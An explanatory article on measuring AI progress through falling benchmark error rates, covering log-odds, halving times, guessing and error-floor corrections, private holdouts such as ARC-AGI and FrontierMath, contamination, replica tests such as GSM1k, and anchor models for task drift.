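# Falling Error Rates on Held-Out Tasks: Measuring AI Progress from Release to Release and Forecasting from It

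## What is a falling error rate, and how is the fall measured?

AI developers release a new model every few weeks or months, each with test scores. These scores usually come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let people compare models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. When the benchmark came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 39% of the questions correctly, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a table the firm compiles from its own test runs, with 96.3%.

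The error rate is the share of test tasks a model fails, or one minus its accuracy. On GPQA Diamond it has fallen from 61% to 3.7%, though the comparison is rough because different people ran the two tests. A series of these figures tracks the error rate from release to release. A release is a model version that a developer makes available or announces on a given date. For example, GPT-4o came out in several versions on different days, and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark scores, keeps them separate.

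People follow these series for different reasons. Buyers want to know whose model is better, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, lists procurement among the decisions that good evaluations inform. Others want to plan. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured how often experienced workers judge AI output acceptable, and conclude from the trend that governments still have some years to prepare for labour-market changes. Others are concerned with safety thresholds, the capability levels at which a developer or regulator expects stronger safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint guide from nine countries and the European Union, lists the risk of cyber misuse as one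 reason to run an evaluation.

### What has to hold for the scores to be comparable

According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, researchers create a benchmark by splitting their data in two, letting model builders use the training part however they like, and ranking the models on the other part. The ranking is informative only if the second part stays out of training. A held-out task is a test task that neither the model nor the people who trained it had access to. NIST's new evaluation programme, AITE, uses held-out tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data*.

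This condition fails when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data, which is called contamination. A model trained on a web page containing the GPQA questions and answers can reproduce an answer without working it out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that training on a benchmark's format, even without its contents, may raise a model's score above what it would reach on unseen material.

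Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test. The harness determines the prompt, tools, memory handling, and limits on time or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the model can run Python code and use up to 1,000,000 tokens, but after 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. Such settings can affect scores more than the difference between two releases does. In the online discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a contributor pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini, a model from early 2025, included two FrontierMath scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch's own run gave 11%. Still, it is sometimes right to vary the settings. Under the International Network's guide, the scoring rules and graders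 should be the same every time, but prompts may differ between models when the aim is to measure the best each can do.

The last of these is selection, which is any choice of models, runs, tests or dates that depends on the scores themselves. Google gave an example from machine-learning competitions on its policy blog. A team looks at its leaderboard score, keeps the changes that raised it and drops the rest, and the score keeps rising after the model has stopped improving.

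Even a clean error rate can describe performance on only the questions in the set or on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, respectively. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. People who forecast from a series of error rates usually care about generalized accuracy.

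### Points, relative error and log-odds

Suppose one release raises accuracy from 50% to 55% and another raises it from 90% to 95%. Both gain 5 percentage points, but the first cuts the error rate by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, and the second cuts it by half, from 10% to 5%. These are very different improvements for someone who has to find and fix the model's mistakes.

A third unit is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of accuracy divided by error rate. At 50% accuracy the log-odds are ln(0.50/0.50) = 0, and at 55% they are ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. At 90% they are 2.20 and at 95% they are 2.94. So the first release gains 0.20 and the second gains 0.75 (calculated from unrounded values). The scale has no upper or lower limit and is symmetric around 50%, so going from 1% to 10% counts as much as going from 90% to 99%. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) expressed its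 benchmarks as error rates, then converted them to log-odds to measure each improvement. The statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI's single score per model) uses the same S-shaped relation between log-odds and accuracy.

| Accuracy | Gain in points | Cut in error | Gain in log-odds | Halving time, if the gain took 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 9 | 9% | 2.40 | 87 months |
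| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 0.20 | 79 months |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 | 12 months |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 0.70 | 12 months |

Changes in percentage points are misleading near the ends of the accuracy scale. A model that scores 98% can gain at most 2 points, so any plot of accuracy flattens near the top however much the models improve, and the flattening is not evidence of a slowdown. Near the bottom, a rise from 1% to 2% looks negligible, although the model now solves twice as many tasks.

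### Halving time

The last column of the table turns relative error into a speed. The halving time is the time in which the error rate falls by half, if it falls at a constant relative rate. Call the halving time h. An error rate that starts at e1 then stands at e1 × 2^(−t/h) after time t. Set this equal to the later error rate e2, take logarithms of both sides, and solve for h:

h = t × ln 2 / ln(e1/e2)

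If error falls from 40% to 10% in 12 months, the ratio e1/e2 is 4, which is two halvings, and h is 6 months.

The formula needs only two scores and gives a halving time whether or not the error fell steadily between them, so a halving time alone is no evidence that the decline is exponential. In the formula, t is calendar time, because counting releases instead would make the result depend on how often developers release models. Release frequency can still affect results plotted by date, since more frequent releases can look like faster progress. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a version of its data with daily values interpolated between record-setting models.

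Halving times make progress look slow when accuracy is low. A model that goes from 1% to 10% accuracy in a year solves ten times as many tasks, but its error rate falls only from 99% to 90%, which gives a halving time of more than seven years. The same gain in log-odds from a starting accuracy of 50% would take the model to about 92%, with a halving time under five months. If log-odds rise at a steady rate s, the error rate shrinks at the relative rate s × accuracy, so the halving time at any moment is ln 2 / (s × accuracy). At 20% accuracy, the halving time is therefore five times as long as it will be near 100%, even though s is the same.

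This problem arises in practice. Mertens and colleagues took more than 6,000 text-based work tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, had 41 language models attempt them, and asked people with relevant job experience whether a manager would accept the results without edits. Among the best models of each period from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task, and the success rate rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. When the output had to be better than an average worker's, the failure rate took longer to halve, at 3.2 to 4.5 years. Yet Mertens and colleagues describe progress at this stricter standard as faster, and it was faster when measured by the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate. That length doubled every 1.6 months at the stricter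 standard and every 2.7 months at the lower one.

Much of the conflict comes from the different starting points. Across all 41 models, 60% of outputs met the lower bar and 27% met the stricter one. By the relation above, that difference alone would make the halving time about 2.2 times as long under the stricter bar, but the reported halving time is only about 1.5 times as long. Progress in log-odds was therefore probably somewhat faster under the stricter bar, although this calculation is rough because the success rates cover all models and the halving times cover only the best ones. Mertens and colleagues also warn that where success hardly depends on task length, a tiny improvement produces a very short doubling time, so they prefer the change in success rates.

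### The correction for guessing

On a four-option test a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, with chance c of being right. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Corrected for guessing, GPT-4's 39% on GPQA Diamond becomes 0.14/0.75, or about 19%. A corrected score of 0 means chance level and 1 means a perfect score. *Think Fast* (2026) puts each benchmark on this scale before combining them. The correction matters most when a test mixes formats. *FactoryBench* (2026) has some items on which random answers earn half the marks and others on which they earn a quarter, so a score of 0.5 shows real ability only on the second kind.

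Correcting for guessing doesn't change halving times if every question has the same number of options. The corrected error rate, 1 − k, equals (1 − a)/(1 − c), which is the raw error rate divided by a constant, and the constant cancels in e1/e2. The correction does change log-odds, so the rise on GPQA Diamond from 39% to 96.3% is 3.7 on raw scores and 4.4 on corrected ones. Where the number of options varies, *MuseBench* (2026) applies the formula to each question separately. A miss then has a weight of 2 on a two-option question and 1.33 on a four-option one, so the correction can change the halving time if models improve faster on one type than on the other.

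The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, but real models can also rule out some of the options. A model that rules out two of four has a one-half chance of guessing correctly, so the standard correction takes away too little. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured this by pooling the answer options from several questions about the same passage and asking the model to assign each question its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should lose nothing, while one that relied on elimination now faces options that are plausible for neighbouring questions. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, the strongest of eleven models lost 3 points and the weakest lost 24, so the gap between them grew from 25 points to 46.

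For a series that runs from weak models to strong ones, this suggests that the early scores overstate ability more than the late ones do, and that progress in points is larger than it looks. Relative error is less affected in some cases. On QuALITY, the worst model makes 6.6 times as many errors as the best in the ordinary format and 6.9 times as many with pooled options. But on GPQA, the ratio between Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.8 Flash falls from 6.1 to 3.7, because the weaker model was already close to chance and its score had little room to fall. Eltahir and colleagues mostly ran the models with extended reasoning switched off, so the effects on published scores may differ in size.

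### The error floor

At the other end of the scale sit the flawed questions. Some have a wrong answer in the key, others leave out information or contradict themselves, like the arithmetic problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. The error floor is the error rate that remains for a perfect solver because some test items are flawed. Progress can only eat into the error above it, so the floor f has to come off both error rates before anyone computes a halving time:

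h = t × ln 2 / ln((e1 − f)/(e2 − f))

In the earlier case, the error rate fell from 40% to 10% in 12 months. With no floor, h is 6 months. With a floor of 5 points, the fall is from 35 to 5, a factor of 7, and h is 4.3 months. With a floor of 8 points, the fall is from 32 to 2, a factor of 16, and h is 3 months. A 3-point disagreement about the quality of the test therefore changes h by almost a third. The same disagreement has little effect further from the floor. If the error rate falls from 80% to 40% in 12 months, h is 10.9 months with a floor of 5 and 10.3 months with a floor of 8. Near saturation, when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them, the estimate of h depends more on the assumed floor than on the scores.

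Ignoring the floor makes steady progress look like it is slowing. For example, if error on sound questions halves every six months and the test has a floor of 5 points, the error rate measured every six months could be 45%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7.5% and 6.25%. The simple formula gives a halving time of 7 months for the first step and 23 months for the last.

Flawed problems put a floor under the error rate, and guesses at its height can be far too low. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cited known uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be safe. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI now adjusts old scores for both guessing and flawed problems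 with the formula (raw score − guessing level)/(maximum − guessing level), where the share of sound problems sets the maximum. A raw score of 40% on the easier tiers of the old version would mean 44% of the solvable problems under the 10% assumption, but 70% with the 43% error rate that Epoch AI found for those tiers.

The share of flawed questions in a benchmark can overstate the floor on its error rate. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from fifteen older benchmarks and rechecked by hand every question that at least one leading model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. This count is a lower bound, because they would have missed any flawed question on which every model matched the answer key. Even so, on four of the benchmarks, including the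 school mathematics test GSM8K, the share of flawed questions was higher than the error rate developers reported. Subtracting that share from the reported rate leaves a negative error rate, which makes no sense as a measure of ability. Models probably often match the key on flawed questions, for instance by reading an ambiguous sentence the way its writer did. Flawed questions did not explain every error, since on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model scored 100%.

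Cleaning the test and rescoring the models is safer than subtracting a guessed error floor. Model responses can help identify questions that may be faulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for questions on which even the most able models' chance of success levels off below 100%. If nobody has cleaned the test, the halving time should be reported for a range of assumed floors.

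Log-odds do not escape this problem, and they have one of their own when only a handful of items remain unsolved. On a 198-question test, one more correct answer in the middle of the scale adds 0.02. Going from seven errors to six adds 0.16, going from two to one adds 0.70, and the last correct answer sends the log-odds to infinity. The newer FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points, and a single problem can make the difference between a large jump and none. At the top of the GPQA Diamond table, two settings of GPT-6 Astra stand at 96.3% and 96.1%, a gap of less than half a question. (Vals AI, another testing firm, no longer runs the benchmark on new models; its archived *GPQA Diamond* page gives saturation as the reason.)

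Those last few questions are also the ones most likely to be flawed. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question sets, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 answer keys without seeing any model's answers, and 125 of its flags held up on a second check. Those flags covered 59 of the 94 questions that none of twelve models had solved and on which at least eight agreed on a non-key answer. Removing every flagged question raised each model's accuracy by two to three points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's error rate dropped from 13.2% to 10.1%, nearly a quarter, with no change to the model. The auditor was itself a language model and clinicians have yet to review its verdicts, so for some of those 59 questions the key may be right and the models may share a mistake.

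## How is test material kept unseen?

Testing a model requires showing it the questions, so every test of a new release risks exposing them. To limit this risk, test makers can keep the questions offline, send them to developers under an agreement, share some and hold back the rest, write a secret version of a public test, or use only tasks that are newer than the model's training data.

### A private set, run offline

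ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize publishes some tasks and divides the rest into semi-private and private sets. For ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) lists 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones.

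Competitors never see the private tasks. They hand in a program, which the organisers run without internet access on four graphics processors for at most 12 hours, and they receive a score. Only a few trusted parties have access to the tasks.

But this excludes the models people most want to know about. GPT, Claude and Gemini need an internet connection to their developers' servers, so ARC Prize can't run them on the private set. The hardware also limits the models that can be run. On those four processors, the open model Qwen3.8-27B generates about 21 million tokens in 12 hours, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, or 62,000 for each test grid. That is enough time for only one long attempt per grid, though the rules allow two. Models of this size are also well behind the best. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Qwen3.8-27B has 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while Claude Opus 5, listed three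 weeks earlier, has 90.4%. A series of private-set scores would be about as clean as such series get, but it would not track the frontier, meaning the sequence of releases that each set a new best score.

### A semi-private set, sent to developers' servers

To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send it the questions over the internet. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for this, and most published ARC-AGI scores come from that set. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the newest version of the test, in which a model plays small games and has to discover the rules and the goal. This version has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones.

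ARC Prize requires every developer whose models it tests to agree to zero data retention, which means deleting the questions and answers after the run. It leaves web search off, does not let developers tune repeatedly against the test, and gives sponsors no access to the questions. It also releases a new version of the test roughly once a year, so that tasks matter less by the time many servers have processed them. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time.

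These safeguards depend on promises that ARC Prize can't check from outside. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that developers must not change their policies later and that everyone who handles the data must follow the rules without error.

Developers can also refuse to make the promise. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. Fable 5 now has ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores in ARC Prize's table, so the two presumably reached an arrangement. The 30-day rule still applies by default to Anthropic's strongest models, including Fable 5.2 from November 2026. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero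 retention for a limited time, and after that a system that lets them store the monitoring data in their own cloud. Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. A safety measure can therefore conflict with keeping a test clean, and this happens with the most capable models, which determine the frontier series.

### A partial holdout: FrontierMath

A benchmark's owner may share part of the material with a developer and hold back the rest. If the developer's models do much better on the shared part than on the held-out part, something is wrong.

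FrontierMath works this way because OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions except for a holdout of 50 problems, for which it gets only the statements. Tier 4, a harder set, came later. By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, access stood as follows:

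| | Problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

No other developer has this access. These counts predate the corrected version of June 2026. For that version, Epoch AI says only that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset.

The holdout is weaker in Tiers 1–3 than in Tier 4. OpenAI has the statements but not the solutions of 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, or collect similar problems for training. In Tier 4, Epoch AI gave OpenAI neither the statements nor the solutions of 20 problems. With only 20 problems, each is worth 5 percentage points, so only a large advantage on the shared part could be distinguished from chance. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the shared and held-out parts did not differ significantly in either Tiers 1–3 or Tier 4.

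Most of the people who wrote the problems did not know about any of this. Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI as its funder without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the benchmark's announcement in November 2024 but received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of o3, a model that OpenAI promoted partly on its FrontierMath score. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until after contributors and researchers had raised concerns. It also conceded that it should have been more open with the contributors.

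OpenAI also agreed not to train on the material. An Epoch AI employee described this agreement as verbal, and at least one contributor asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept to it. As the employee described it, the agreement covered only training, so OpenAI could keep to it and still use scores on the shared problems for selection (choosing between versions of a model).

### How private items get out

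Private test items can leak through server logs, question writers, funders, web search during the test, and repeated scoring. FrontierMath illustrates the risk from funders, and Claude Fable 5 illustrates the risk from server logs.

Question writers can leak test material because they know the questions and usually the answers. They can reuse a good problem in a lecture, discuss it online or sell a variant to another company. Some also run their drafts through the models that the test is meant to evaluate. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had linguists write sentences with subtle errors for *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, and kept the ones that current frontier models did worst on. This presumably required sending the drafts to the developers' servers before the benchmark existed.

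Web search can leak test items, because a model that looks up a question sends it to a search engine. ARC Prize leaves search off for this reason. Search can also make a problem easier than its author expected, even when nothing has leaked. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI concluded in a preliminary analysis that the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

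Repeated scoring leaks information about a test set even if no outsider has seen it. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 "theoretically free of leakage". Five months later, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimated that organisers had disclosed about 10,000 scores on those tasks over four competitions. Each score reveals very little, but if a team changes only how its program handles large grids and the score rises by two points, the team has learned something about the large grids in the hidden set. With enough submissions, it can fit its program to the 100 tasks without seeing them. In the 2025 competition, ARC Prize therefore based the running standings on the semi-private set and used the private set for the final ranking. Entrants had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores.

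A private test can also lose its value without a leak. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent tasks in the style of the public ones and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeat. After millions of such tasks, the hidden ones will resemble those the model has trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. It cites a passage of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI, yet the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC-AGI does. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 trained on ARC-AGI material, but much of that material is public, and a model could learn the colour code from it without training on lookalike tasks.

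For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, so training on lookalikes of the public games should help less, though a developer can still train on puzzle games in general. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on that genre of game, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

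### A sealed replica of a public test

When a test has been public for years, its questions are probably in the training data of every new model. One remedy is to write a private replica, a set of new questions that match the old ones in subject, style and difficulty, and run models on both. GSM1k is a replica of the school mathematics test GSM8K. A model's replica gap is its accuracy on the public test minus its accuracy on the replica, and a large gap suggests that the model has memorised some of the public questions. A replica can leak in the same ways as a semi-private set, because its writers and the testers can see the questions, and running a commercial model sends them to the developer's servers.

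Its particular weakness is that the new questions may not match the public test in difficulty. If they are slightly harder, every model has a replica gap, including those that never saw the public test. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early example from handwriting recognition. The training data came from Census workers and the official test data from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on the Census workers' writing did much worse on the students', though no test material had leaked.

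ARC Prize's public and semi-private sets show how hard it is to match two test sets in difficulty. ARC Prize accepts a new score from an outside team only if the system's scores on the two sets agree. They may differ by up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, by up to 3 on ARC-AGI-2, where the difficulty is better matched, and by up to 15 on ARC-AGI-3. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expects the semi-private score to be higher because the public games are harder. But *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's own paper, calls the public games "materially easier". A gap between the two scores is hard to interpret without knowing which set is easier and by how much.

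An older case has the same problem. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave a preview version of o3 82.8% on the public evaluation tasks and 75.7% on the semi-private ones. OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the separate public training set. Some of the 7-point gap may reflect overfitting, but the public tasks are easier anyway, so the two scores alone can't settle it. (Several models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves almost no room for a gap.)

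Chance produces score gaps even between well-matched sets. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that its makers tuned on the public evaluation tasks. It scored 76.1% on those and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, which they take as a sign of limited overfitting. At this level of accuracy, scores on two equally difficult sets of 120 tasks would differ by about 4 points on average by chance. The 3-point gap is therefore compatible with either no overfitting or a fair amount of it.

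### Tasks newer than the training data

A model can't have memorised a problem written after its training data ended. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their release dates, so testers can score each model on problems released after its cutoff. MathArena runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. Questions about future events, such as those in ForecastBench, give the strongest protection because nobody can leak an answer that doesn't exist yet, but testers have to wait for the events before they can score anything.

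Anyone, including developers, can see the questions in LiveCodeBench and MathArena, so only their date keeps them out of a model's training data. A problem from March 2025 is unseen by a model whose data ends in January 2025, but may well be in the training data of a model from 2026. Testers also have to know when a model's training data ends, and developers may add newer material in later stages of training. To follow progress over several years, testers therefore need a steady supply of new problems, and they end up comparing an old model's score on old problems with a new model's score on new ones. Progress looks too slow if the new problems are harder and too fast if they are easier.

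Thomas and colleagues measured this kind of drift in October 2026. They tested 13 open models, six of them both with and without extended reasoning, on 12 datasets of dated items, including news questions, patents, court decisions and medical abstracts. The models stayed the same, so any change in score between earlier and later items had to come from the tasks or from how well the models' training fitted them. Scores did change, though not always in the same direction. In a separate run, two versions of GPT-5.6 both did better on later news questions and worse on later scientific papers, where they had to identify which paper a passage cites. The model chooses among papers cited in the same article, so longer reference lists alone would make that task harder.

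They then asked which past scores best predict a model's score in the next period. Among single years, the latest always predicted best, and older years predicted progressively worse. They also compared forecasts based on the latest score with forecasts based on the average of all earlier periods, which is closer to what an ordinary benchmark score represents, and with forecasts from Chronos-2, a time-series forecasting model. The table gives each forecast's average error in percentage points.

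| Forecast | By year | By month | LiveCodeBench, by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past periods | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest period only | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Using only the latest period's score cut the error by 35% for years, 20% for months and 45% on LiveCodeBench. Chronos-2 cut it by 37% for years and 38% for months, but did slightly worse than the latest score on LiveCodeBench.

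Contamination could partly explain why recent scores predict better, because a model that has seen the old problems but not the new ones will score lower after its cutoff. Thomas and colleagues checked this on LiveCodeBench by using only months after each model's cutoff, both as the months to forecast and as the source of the scores used to forecast them. The advantage of the latest month was still 39%. They also ran two Gemma 3 models on Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019, all from well before the models' cutoff, and the scores still changed considerably from year to year.

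The LiveCodeBench figures are noisy because it has only about 44 problems per month. Luck alone would change a model's score by about 8 points from one month to the next, which is roughly the error of the latest-month forecast. Drift is clearer over longer periods. When Thomas and colleagues grouped related models, the error was 8.2 points for scores one month old and 18.7 points for scores twelve months old. Changes this large can easily hide the difference between two releases.

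### Separating drift from progress with an anchor model

The remedy is to keep an old model and run it again on every new batch. Its abilities don't change, so a change in its score measures the change in the tasks. Such a model is called an anchor. In log-odds, the calculation is:

drift = anchor on new batch − anchor on old batch

progress = new model on new batch − anchor on new batch

Suppose the best model in January scores 60% on January's problems, and a new release in July scores 70% on July's problems. The error rate seems to have fallen from 40% to 30% in six months, which implies a halving time of about 14 months. But when the testers run the January model on July's problems, it scores only 50%, so July's batch was harder. In log-odds, the January model's score fell from 0.41 to 0, a drift of −0.41. The new release scores 0.85 on the same July problems, so the progress is 0.85.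 Adding that to the January model's original 0.41 gives 1.25, or 78% accuracy on January's problems. On tasks of constant difficulty, the error rate therefore fell from 40% to 22%, and the halving time is about 7 months, half the estimate made without the January model as an anchor.

This assumes that a harder batch lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount. Thomas and colleagues did not test anchor models, but one of their analyses bears on the assumption. For each dataset and period, they computed a shared error by averaging the forecast error over all 19 models. Removing this shared error cut the advantage of the latest month over the average of all past months from 20% to 3%. So the latest month's score mostly added information about a shift common to all models, which is what an anchor measures. When they used years instead of months, the advantage dropped only from 35% to 26%.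 Over longer periods, models also shift relative to one another, and a single anchor can't correct for that.

In one of the datasets, which asks for the subject category of a scientific paper, the ranking of two models reversed. For each of the 11 years being predicted, Llama 3.1 70B had the best average over earlier years, but Qwen3 32B with extended reasoning was the best model in 10 of those 11 years. Someone using Llama as the only anchor would have mistaken part of its decline for harder tasks.

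It is therefore better to use several anchors from different developers and check how far they disagree. The anchors should have open weights, because a developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Their training data should end before the first batch, since otherwise the drop in scores at the cutoff will look like drift. Their scores also need to stay well away from 0% and 100%, so testers have to replace anchors from time to time, running the old and new ones on the same few batches. Each anchor's score has sampling error, so corrections based on small batches are unreliable.

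### What secrecy costs

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* objects to private holdouts in general because outside researchers can't reproduce a score on questions they can't see. Burkert and colleagues publish a leaderboard and some sample items but keep the test items private, and ARC Prize publishes its testing code and the models' outputs on public tasks. This lets others check the method, but they still have to take the private scores on trust.

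They can't look for mistakes in the questions either. In the version of FrontierMath that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026, only 12 of 338 problems are public. The correction came about a year and a half after the benchmark was announced, and mathematicians would probably have found many of the errors sooner if they could have read the problems. Publishing questions doesn't guarantee that errors are found quickly, though. GSM8K had been public for years when Vendrow and colleagues found flawed questions in it.

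Test makers can replace some of this outside checking with paid checking. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public independently solved each task included in ARC-AGI-2, which should rule out most unsolvable tasks. The same method would be expensive for FrontierMath, where a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

Dated tasks avoid much of this drawback, because testers don't have to keep them secret once they have run the models. LiveCodeBench publishes each model's result on each problem, so Thomas and colleagues could measure the benchmark's drift without asking anyone for access.

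## How can real improvement be told from contamination?

Suppose a new release beats the previous one on a test that has been public for years. Some of the gain may be ability, and some may come from training on the questions. To separate them, testers can run both releases on fresh items of the same kind as well, for instance on a sealed replica. The gain on the fresh items estimates the real improvement. The growth of the replica gap estimates the inflation. With invented numbers:

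| | Public test | Replica | Replica gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older release | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| Newer release | 85% | 74% | 11 points |
| Change | +15 | +8 | +7 |

Scores rose by 15 points on the public test but by only 8 on the replica, which uses fresh problems. If the releases came out a year apart, the implied halving time of the error rate is 12 months on the public test and 31 months on the replica.

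A model may score lower on a replica of a test than on the original only because the replica is harder. Comparing this gap across two releases helps, since any added difficulty that lowers both releases' replica scores by the same number of points cancels out.

A harder replica usually won't lower every model's score by the same number of points, though. If a replica lowers every model's log-odds by 0.3, a clean model with 50% on the public test gets 43% on the replica, a gap of 7 points, while a clean model with 95% gets 93%, a gap of under 2. The gap shrinks by almost 6 points without any contamination, which would hide that much real inflation in the newer release. Subtracting in log-odds is therefore safer. In the table, the gain in log-odds is 0.89 on the public test and 0.38 on the replica, so a little under half of the apparent progress is real.

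The growth of the gap also combines four scores, each with its own sampling error, so it is noisier than any of them.

### GSM1k, a replica of a school mathematics test

The best-known replica is GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested the leading models of the day on both GSM1k and GSM8K and found that accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Those models are now out of date, but the study's design is still the standard for this kind of check.

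Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 remained after each was independently solved a second time, and 1,375 after a further quality audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, which makes problems harder for language models, so Zhang and colleagues discarded some until the answer sizes matched, leaving 1,205.

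They then compared the difficulty of GSM8K and GSM1k in three ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k is, if anything, a little easier. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both. This last check is probably the weakest, because models that old presumably solved few problems on either test.

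Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k in almost every release and size. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. GPT, Claude and Gemini showed little or no gap, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new GSM1k problems. Several obscure models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on them.

The pattern across model families is stronger evidence than any single gap. With 1,205 problems in the replica and about 1,300 in the public test, chance alone can produce a 3-point gap at 80% accuracy, but it wouldn't repeatedly produce such gaps in one developer's models. A harder replica can't explain the result either, since some models at every level of accuracy had almost no gap.

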